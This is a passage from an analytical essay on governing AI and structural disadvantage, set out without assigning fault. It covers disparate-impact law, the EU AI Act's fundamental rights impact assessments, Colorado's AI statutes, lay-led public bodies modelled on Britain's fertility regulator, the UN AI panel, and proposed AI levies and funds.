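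An independent, government-appointed steering group concluded in 2013 that it was too early to judge the duty's effects, and complained that some public bodies produced more paperwork than the law required. In 2016 a House of Lords committee on disabled people and the Equality Act recommended that Parliament strengthen the duty by requiring public bodies to take "all proportionate steps" towards its aims, which would bring it closer to a duty to reform. The present version mainly ensures that officials know whom their decisions will harm. This is useful, but it did not keep the fund open.

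Of the laws discussed here, the equality duty comes closest to the argument that non-contributors also bear responsibility. A newly elected British council would have to consider how high deposits affect women bringing up children alone, even though it had no part in creating the housing market. It could then lawfully decide to do nothing. Poverty is not a protected characteristic, but section 1 of the same Act contains a separate duty to consider inequalities that result from socio-economic disadvantage. Scotland brought that duty into force in 2018 and Wales in 2021.

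### Disparate impact in the United States

American law also restricts some practices that disadvantage a group unintentionally. Under the disparate impact rule, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it excludes one group much more often than another and has no adequate justification. The rule goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a power company that required a high school diploma or passing scores on general tests for better jobs. Far fewer Black than white men in North Carolina had a diploma, and the company had not shown that either requirement measured the ability to do the work.

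An employment claim has three steps. Workers must first show that a particular practice causes the difference. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the workers can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well and exclude fewer people.

Since 1978, federal agencies have compared groups' success rates as a rough guide. If 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants pass a test, the second rate is half the first. The agencies generally treat anything below four-fifths as a warning sign. The employer can keep the test if it can show that people who pass do the job better.

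An institution incurs this liability through the present effect of its own practice. Courts can order the employer to change the practice and pay lost wages, but federal employment law reserves punitive damages for intentional discrimination. Like the person who spilled water on the laptop, the employer has to pay but does not deserve blame. The rule does not apply to someone who had nothing to do with the practice. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that disparate-impact claims also apply to housing, but stressed that a statistical gap is not enough unless the defendant's policy caused it. A landlord whose deposit rule excludes families with children might therefore have to justify it, while the charity would not.

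In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directed agencies to give such cases low priority and to review existing rules and lawsuits. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations on organisations that receive federal money. Congress wrote the employment rule into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue. But they can expect much less help from the federal government.

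The order's main argument is that fear of liability pushes employers to balance their workforce by race, which is itself discrimination. This danger is real. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, Connecticut, which had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. But an employer that can easily show that its test predicts good work has little reason to adopt quotas. Easier ways of checking tests would therefore reduce the pressure while still catching tests that don't predict good work. The order's approach would not catch those tests.

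### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use an AI system for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk, such as decisions about jobs, education or public benefits. This requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for managing critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt. The requirement does not normally apply to a private firm that uses AI to choose its staff, although recruitment is on the high-risk list.

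The assessment has to describe:

- the process in which the organisation will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

Suppose a European city wants software to rank applicants for a housing subsidy. Its officials would have to ask, for example, whether the software gives low scores to people who move often, and who in the city moves often. They would use the developer's information about the system's limits, and could reuse an earlier assessment if the case was similar. They would then send the results to the authority that supervises AI products, and update the assessment if the facts changed.

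The city does not need that authority's permission to start. Article 27 does not explicitly prohibit using the system after a bad result, although other parts of the Act, data protection law or discrimination law may. The Act as adopted in 2024 also omits Article 27 from its list of duties with EU-wide maximum fines, so the penalties depend largely on national law. However, public authorities must include a summary of the assessment when they register their use of a system in an EU database, which gives outsiders a basis for criticism.

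A future effect triggers the duty, regardless of the city's history. But the article covers only harm from the use of the system. If the software ranked applicants the same way the city's staff do now, the assessment might find little new risk, and the software would not have caused the two-year wait for a subsidy. The forward-looking argument would also cover whether the city should shorten the wait.

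The duty was due to apply from August 2026 but has not started yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 27 concerns the listed uses, so organisations will have to carry out assessments from the earlier date.

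### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that came closer to a duty to prevent disadvantage. It required companies that built or used high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, even if no one had yet been harmed. The law firm Lathrop GPM notes that businesses criticised the law's broad requirements for risk management and impact assessments.

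The law never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in federal court, which temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. It is due to start on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*). Zweifel-Keegan still expected it to start on that date as of 20 November (2026, *A view from DC*).

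The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces the duty to prevent discrimination with duties to inform people and let them object. It applies when the output of automated technology affects the result of a decision, and plays more than a trivial part in it, where the decision concerns a person's education, job, home, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. The organisation must give notice beforehand that it uses such technology. If the decision goes against the person, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the result and must not simply accept the software's output.

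If Sandy lived in Colorado and a landlord rejected her because of a score from screening software, she would have these rights. She might also have them if her score led the landlord to ask her for a much larger deposit than similar applicants paid. But the landlord in Young's story follows local custom and uses no software, so she would have none of these rights. Using the technology triggers the notice requirement, and a bad outcome for a particular person triggers the other rights. These rules apply without proof of fault, but they don't require anyone to improve the next tenant's prospects.

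Fault still matters when someone claims compensation. A person who suffers unlawful discrimination can sue the software's developer and the organisation that used it under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and the court must divide responsibility for any compensation between them according to their relative fault. Neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. The developer is not liable if the organisation used the software in a way the developer neither intended nor advertised.

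The law also exempts hospitals, health insurers and other organisations covered by federal health privacy law from most of these duties, except in decisions about employment, though they must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. If cost-predicting software wrongly ranked a patient as healthy, the patient would usually have no right under this law to an explanation or a review. The duties apply to small organisations and non-profits, however, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, so the charity in Sandy's city would probably have to comply if it used an algorithm to choose tenants.

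Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and he has $46,190 in extra funding to do so in the first year. If a violation can be corrected, he must normally give the organisation 60 days to correct it before he sues. He does not have to wait if the organisation broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The 60-day rule expires in 2030.

He also has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His department published a draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for at least twelve months to comply. In the Chamber's submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the department has offered businesses only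 a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The promise is not binding. If the department keeps it, a landlord who carelessly fails to explain a rejection will face little risk, even though the law requires the explanation regardless of intent.

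## Public bodies and funds for AI built on this reasoning

Colorado's new law gives a rejected tenant rights against a landlord who relied on software, but it gives no one the job of finding out whether landlords' use of such software across the state is making it harder for people without savings to rent a home. Jude Browne, a political theorist at the University of Cambridge, argues that most AI governance leaves such tasks undone, and that governments should redesign their public bodies to take them on.

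### Why Browne wants different public bodies

In *The Problem of Structural Injustice*, Browne (2025) takes up a question from Young's work about who is responsible when no one is liable. The answer depends on what Browne calls untraceability, meaning that the causes of a structural injustice are too many and too entangled for anyone to trace them to an agent at fault. This tracing is impossible at a given time and place, however thorough the investigation, although new tools may later change that. McKeown and others have brought structural injustice closer to blame, and Browne accepts that separating the two more sharply goes against current thinking.

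In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car needed a human safety driver, and the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme. A court can decide whether Vasquez was negligent, but not what Browne regards as the structural question: which choices people should keep making for themselves as machines take over more of them.

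Hiring software can disadvantage people without anyone being at fault. Suppose that ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular person is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If all ten use the same software and it always gives a person the same score, they reject the same half, and the chance is 1 in 2. Each employer still rejects half of its applicants, so an audit of any one employer's rejection rate would find no change. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues call this effect "outcome homogenization" in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). Real employers use different tools and set their own criteria, so the effect will usually be much weaker than in this example.

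Browne describes the main instruments of AI governance, including ethics frameworks, the EU's data protection law and its AI Act, as based on liability. Browne would keep them but thinks they cannot deal with structural effects. The description fits the AI Act only loosely, because the Act imposes duties on companies without requiring proof of wrongdoing. But those duties mostly concern one system and the organisations that sell or use it. Ten employers could each obey the rules, and complete an impact assessment where the law requires one, without noticing that together they had shut out the same people.

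Young doubted that governments would correct structural injustice, because they often depend on the private interests that gain from it. Browne agrees that this is common but thinks it is avoidable. A state can coordinate millions of small decisions, which social movements cannot do. British public bodies already employ about 300,000 people and have budgets of more than £220 billion. In *Putting the Public into the Public Body*, Browne (2025) proposes to rebalance public and private interests inside such bodies through "lay-centric" governance, which would give members of the public much more weight than they have now.

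The last step, putting lay people in charge, needs more support than the others. If blame cannot deal with structural effects, somebody should look for those effects without assigning blame, but that could be a panel of economists. The case for lay members depends on a further claim, that people with a financial or professional stake in a technology will pay too little attention to its effects on everyone else. The British fertility regulator, which Browne has studied in detail, provides some evidence about this.

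### The fertility regulator

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in Britain in 1978. In 1984, a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that an independent authority control the new techniques. Its members would include scientists and doctors, but lay people would be well represented and a lay person would always chair it, so that the public could trust it not to favour sectional interests. Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) in 1990. HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) describes the law that established it as the first of its kind in the world.

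The authority licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, and advises the government on questions the law has not settled. One of these concerned mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Doctors can move the nuclear DNA from an egg or embryo with unhealthy mitochondria into a donor's healthy one, so that the child does not inherit a serious disease. Newspapers called these children "three-parent babies". The authority consulted experts, religious groups, local discussion groups and individuals, then recommended allowing licensed clinics to use the technique under strict rules. Parliament changed the law in 2015. A year later the authority licensed the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit the genes of embryos for research. At the time, China was the only other country that allowed this.

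These decisions are good evidence that lay members don't necessarily block a technology, but weaker evidence that lay members are the reason the decisions were good, since there is no otherwise identical authority run by scientists to compare with.

The authority's later history shows how a government can weaken such a body without abolishing it. The coalition government that took office in 2010 planned to close it and move its work elsewhere, but gave up after strong opposition in Parliament. By 2015 ministers had abolished 290 other bodies and merged another 165 into fewer than 70. Browne explains in *The Regulatory Gift* that the remaining bodies had to justify their existence every three years and consider the desirability of economic growth in their decisions. The government also wanted £3 of savings for every £1 of new costs that regulation imposed on business.

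This put the authority in an awkward position, because it needed more money from clinics while having to show that it was not a burden on them. In 2015/16 it received 79 per cent of its income from fees paid by the clinics and laboratories it regulated, and it had 66 staff, a hiring freeze and a deficit of about £885,000. Its board feared that the authority would become less able to enforce its requirements. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, argued that a growth duty would be either unnecessary, because regulators must already act proportionately, or harmful, because it would weaken justified decisions.

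Browne calls this kind of reform a "regulatory gift". A government openly weakens a regulator for the industry's benefit and presents this as being in the public interest. In regulatory capture, by contrast, the industry turns its regulator away from the public interest. Browne accepts that regulatory gifts sometimes do serve the public, for example by cutting waste.

The authority's remit was also limited from the beginning, and Browne, in *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance*, considers it limited to liability. Some large companies, including Apple and Facebook, have paid for employees to freeze their eggs. A regulator of clinics can check that the procedure is safe, but it has no mandate to ask whether the benefit will lead women to postpone having children and let employers avoid making work compatible with family life. A lay chair therefore does not make a body deal with structural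 effects unless its mandate includes them.

### Citizens' panels and their limits

A government could instead ask a citizens' assembly about AI. In such an assembly, also called a mini-public, people chosen largely at random hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. The best-known example met in Ireland from 2016, with 99 citizens and a judge as chair. It recommended replacing the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban in a 2018 referendum.

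Browne discusses the Irish assembly and the limits of citizens' panels before turning to permanent public bodies that keep some of a panel's features but also have regulatory powers. The Irish case helps to explain why those powers matter, because the assembly could only make recommendations and politicians had to decide whether to hold a referendum. The assembly's question, whether to keep the ban, also had a final answer. But the effects of hiring software change whenever employers adopt a new version, and an assembly that dissolved after five weekends could not track them.

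*Gatekeepers or Guardians?* reports growing concern that the bodies commissioning panels co-opt them or push them towards a particular result, and cites research finding that panels tend to reflect the preferences of elites. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that citizens who did not take part have no particular reason to accept the result, because they have not heard the arguments. Her objection also applies to decisions made by lay members of a public body. Publishing the reasons for each decision and letting parliament overrule it would meet part of the objection, but people who never read the reasons would still have to rely on others' judgement.

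*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* suggests that an assembly could set out the values that should guide AI policy and later review whether institutions had followed them, while others dealt with technical questions, secret information and emergencies. A similar division seems sensible inside a permanent body, with lay members deciding which disadvantages to look for and how much risk is acceptable, and staff carrying out the tests.

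### Capture and expertise

A lay-led body might still come to depend on the industry it oversees. Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England during the 2008 financial crisis, said that banks had put so much time, money and legal effort into arguing that they were following the rules that regulators found their job extraordinarily difficult, even though nobody had bought the regulators off. Some scholars describe a related problem, "information capture", in which technical detail leaves regulators dependent on industry experts. Lay members seem more exposed to this than specialists, because they are less likely to notice when an expert leaves something out.

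Lay members may be less exposed to some forms of capture than members from the industry. A former software executive on the board may share the industry's assumptions and hope to return to it, while a bus driver who serves for three years probably does neither. The two groups have different weaknesses, which is a reason to include both. The body would also need its own engineers, with access to the software, so that its lay members did not have to rely on a company's description of it.

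David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how the United States changed the algorithm that decides which patients are offered donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families gained a place in it. The participants disagreed about how to weigh a patient's age and expected survival against fairness to people who had waited a long time, but they reached a compromise that most of them could accept. This suggests that lay people can help settle the values in a technical system, but the process took ten years. A body for AI could not spend that long on each product, so it would have to settle general rules slowly and let its staff apply them quickly.

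### What the mandate should be

Browne's proposal is mainly about who should govern. The argument from future disadvantage also has implications for what a public body should do, how governments should pay for it and when it should stop. These questions would arise, for example, if a state set up a body to oversee the software landlords use to choose tenants.

A public body for AI should be able to act when it has good evidence that a tool will shut more people out, without first having to prove that a company broke a rule. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in a release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), says that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

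Acting early still requires evidence, and the amount should depend on the measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new tool threatens to shut 1,000 tenants out of the market. Ordering its vendor to publish test results would prevent 400 of these exclusions if it worked, but would do as much harm as 50 exclusions. By the test used earlier, the order is justified if its chance of working is above 50 ÷ 400, or 12.5 per cent. A ban would prevent all 1,000 if it worked, but would do as much harm as 600, because landlords also use the tool to approve people they would otherwise reject. It would be justified only if its chance of working were above 60 per cent. The body could therefore order publication on much weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

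The members should include people from the groups at risk. The state could draw names at random from people who have rented in the past five years, which would make members hard to lobby in advance and include tenants who belong to no organisation. But members chosen this way would have no one to support them against a vendor's lawyers. Tenants' unions could instead nominate members, who would then have colleagues to advise them and protest if the body ignored them. A mixture seems best, with pay for everyone, since otherwise only tenants who can afford unpaid days off could serve.

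The money should come from those best able to pay, whether or not they are at fault. The fertility authority's budget shows why the method of collection matters too. If the body charged a fee for each tool it approved, it would lose income whenever it refused one. The state could instead collect a levy on sales and fix the body's budget for five years. At 0.5 per cent, vendors with local sales of $400 million, $150 million and $50 million would pay $2 million, $750,000 and $250,000. Sales are only a rough guide to ability to pay, because a company with high sales can still lose money. A levy on profits would be fairer in that respect, but companies can move profits abroad more easily than sales.

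The body should measure its results against a baseline. Suppose that landlords now reject 30 per cent of applicants with steady wages but no savings, and that forecasters expect 38 per cent in two years without any action. If the actual figure is then 33 per cent, these tenants are worse off than before, but the body may still have prevented 5 rejections in every 100 applications. Someone else should publish the forecast before the body starts work, because a body that set its own baseline could always make itself look successful. If the state introduced the rules in some cities a year before others, it could also compare cities with and without them during that year.

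Finally, the mandate needs a limit, since the US Supreme Court has objected to remedies with no stopping point. A compulsory review by the legislature is safer than an automatic end date, which looks simpler but would let opponents close the body by doing nothing if legislators didn't find time to renew it. The review must assess whether rejections would be likely to rise again without the body, and the body should close if they would not. In the British reviews held every three years, by contrast, public bodies had to justify their existence to a government committed to reducing their number.

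Reviews can also be used to update a mandate that is still needed. In 2023 the HFEA asked for changes to the law that governs it, after 33 years in which the fertility sector, scientific knowledge and public attitudes had changed significantly.

### The UN's panel and Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss it. Both can consider a problem without first finding anyone at fault.

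The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, not for their governments. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They finished a preliminary report in about three months and published it on 1 July. According to Xinhua, it covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. One co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The other, the journalist Maria Ressa, said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

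Ressa's remark is close to Browne's argument because it concerns incentives rather than a culprit. But the panel is made up of experts, not lay people. They come from every region, which should make them more likely to notice problems outside rich countries, though a professor from Nairobi does not necessarily know what a data labeller there needs. The panel could be most useful for measurement. If it reported the same indicators every year, such as how many countries can test an AI system in their own main languages, governments would have a baseline that no single country or company controlled.

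The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) lists governments, technology companies, academics and civil society among the participants. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the meeting called for an inclusive, collaborative system of global governance and a move from abstract ethics to practical measures. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted greater access for the billions of people the technology has left out. Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly president, cited figures according to which 99 per cent of deepfakes are sexually suggestive and 96 per cent target women and girls.

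These are the right subjects for a body concerned with future disadvantage. But the Dialogue is a platform for discussion, so it cannot make a government ban a product or pay for anything. Participants who called for practical measures will have another chance in New York in May 2027. That session would achieve more if governments brought commitments that the panel could check a year later, such as an amount of money or a number of trained auditors.

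### Money for capacity in poorer countries

Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the Geneva meeting that the uneven distribution of infrastructure and advanced models leaves countries of the global South without enough capacity to evaluate technology, audit its safety and set standards (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). He thought that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were widening the gap, and that open-source models offered a way to adapt AI to local needs. He also praised China's help through the UN, but that praise needs independent support because the article comes from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The gap he described is plausible regardless of the source.

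In February 2026, at an international AI summit in New Delhi, Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to close such gaps by paying for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. His target was $3 billion, which he pointed out was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. He did not claim that technology companies had caused poorer countries' lack of computers, and his argument does not depend on that claim because it is based on ability to pay.

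Other sponsors have announced money for related purposes. In 2023 Britain, Canada and other partners announced £80 million for AI projects in developing countries, starting in Africa. Current AI, a foundation that supports AI in the public interest, began in 2025 with commitments of $400 million towards the $2.5 billion it hoped to raise in five years. Later that year the United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa.

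All these sums are pledges, which are a poor measure of what a country has received. Sponsors may spread the money over many years, or provide it as credit that recipients can spend only on one company's computers. A fund can also take a long time to make its first payments, as the loss and damage fund did. Sponsors should therefore publish what they promised, what they have paid each year and what the money bought.

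What the money should buy also depends on what would happen without it. Cheap or free models are already spreading to poorer countries, so a fund that mainly paid for access might buy what people would soon have had anyway. Without outside money, far fewer institutions would train local auditors, because no company earns much from having its products checked in Wolof or Quechua. As with rural American hospitals, money for testing would also be useful whichever tools turned out to be good. The testing gap that Song described therefore seems a better target for a small fund than computing power, which is expensive and quickly goes out of date.

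### Levies and shares in AI profits

Other proposals would raise much more by taking a share of what AI companies earn. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits from advanced AI. A company that thinks such profits unlikely loses little by signing, so the promise should be easier to obtain early. The share would rise as profits grew relative to the world's total economic output. The table applies the report's illustrative rates to a world output of $120 trillion a year.

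| Part of a company's annual profit | Share of world output | Rate on that part |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above $12 trillion | Above 10% | 50% |

A company with a profit of $200 billion would pay 1 per cent of $80 billion, or $800 million. One with a profit of $2 trillion would pay 1 per cent of $1.08 trillion and 20 per cent of $800 billion, nearly $171 billion in total. The clause raises little unless AI makes a company more profitable than any has ever been. It is therefore a kind of insurance against extreme concentration of wealth, but a weak source of money for addressing disadvantages that people face now.

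A tax on use would start earlier. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of a model go to the government. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that large companies pay 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares to a national fund, and that landowners pay a similar tax on privately held land. Every adult citizen would receive an equal part of the proceeds.

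Neither proposal depends on fault, but neither is mainly a way to reduce structural disadvantage. An equal payment to every citizen would help Sandy with her deposit, but it would also help her landlord, and if apartments near the mall remained scarce, he could raise her rent and collect part of her payment. A fund that built apartments would be more likely to improve her position. A national dividend would also give nothing to people in countries without large AI companies, even if their work or data had helped build the models.

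Alaska has run a similar public fund since 1976, when voters set aside part of the state's oil income. The fund has paid residents a dividend since 1982 ($1,000 each in 2025), and they do not have to show that an oil company harmed them to receive it. But the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must approve the dividend money each year, so the amount now depends on budget negotiations. An AI fund for long-term work, such as training auditors, would need a firmer funding commitment.

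International levies exist too. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a network of laboratories that share samples of influenza viruses. Since 2012, companies that use the network to make vaccines, drugs and tests have together paid the WHO about $28 million a year. The WHO uses part of this money to prepare poorer countries for a pandemic. The companies pay because they benefit, not because they caused influenza. They also have a strong reason to keep paying, since they need the samples.

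The Cali Fund, which the parties to the UN's biodiversity treaty launched in February 2025, has had much less success. It asks larger companies that profit from digital records of genes, including AI companies, to contribute 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. At least half of the money should support indigenous peoples and local communities. Contributions are voluntary, and companies can already use most of the records for free. The first contribution was $1,000, from the British start-up TierraViva AI in late 2025.

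The two cases suggest that a voluntary AI levy will raise little unless paying gives companies something they need. Governments could, for example, allow only companies that pay to sell AI to public hospitals and schools. Otherwise they would have to make the levy compulsory, which is easier to justify if they can show that poorer people or countries are owed the money as a matter of justice. An international levy also needs the agreement of the countries where the largest companies are based. The United States voted against the UN panel even though it can only publish reports, which suggests that agreement on a levy would be difficult to get.

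### When outsiders design the help

Even a well-funded body may do harm if outsiders decide what people need. Gädeke warns that opponents of domination may reproduce it, and this applies as much to a foundation that gives a ministry free software as to a charity that guarantees deposits. The research on clothing factories that Young cites suggests that such efforts may also be ineffective, since monitoring that did not involve workers often was.

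Young describes garment workers who often have no formal contracts and whose employers keep poor records of their hours, or none. An inspector who visits for a day will therefore find little evidence of unpaid work. The workers know how many hours they worked, but they may lose their jobs if they tell an inspector hired by the factory. If the inspector reports that conditions are acceptable, the workers are worse off than before the visit, because buyers abroad have a reason to stop asking questions.

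AI audits could fail in the same way. Suppose a fund gives clinics in a poor country software that decides which patients to see first, and hires a foreign laboratory to check it. The laboratory compares the scores with the clinics' records and finds no bias. But some women cannot travel to a clinic without a relative, so the records understate how ill they are, much as health spending understated the illness of Black patients in the United States. A local nurse could have told the auditors this at the start, but once a respected laboratory had certified the software, the nurse's complaint would be harder to believe.

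Consulting nurses and patients' groups after the fund has chosen the software is too late, because the only question left is how to introduce it. They should help decide whether the clinics need software at all, or whether the money would do more good paying another nurse. They should also be able to complain to someone who works for neither the fund nor the ministry. This will slow some projects, and a fund that needs quick results to satisfy its donors will be tempted to avoid it.

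Governments do not always speak for the people a structure disadvantages, so giving recipient countries half the seats on a fund's board is only a partial safeguard. A ministry may want AI software because it will reduce the number of nurses. Reserving some seats for workers' and patients' organisations would help, but an authoritarian government could control those too. There, a fund may have to choose between working through officials it does not trust and paying independent groups abroad that can speak more freely. If neither gives patients any influence, the fund may do better to spend the money elsewhere, at least when the tools would decide who receives care.
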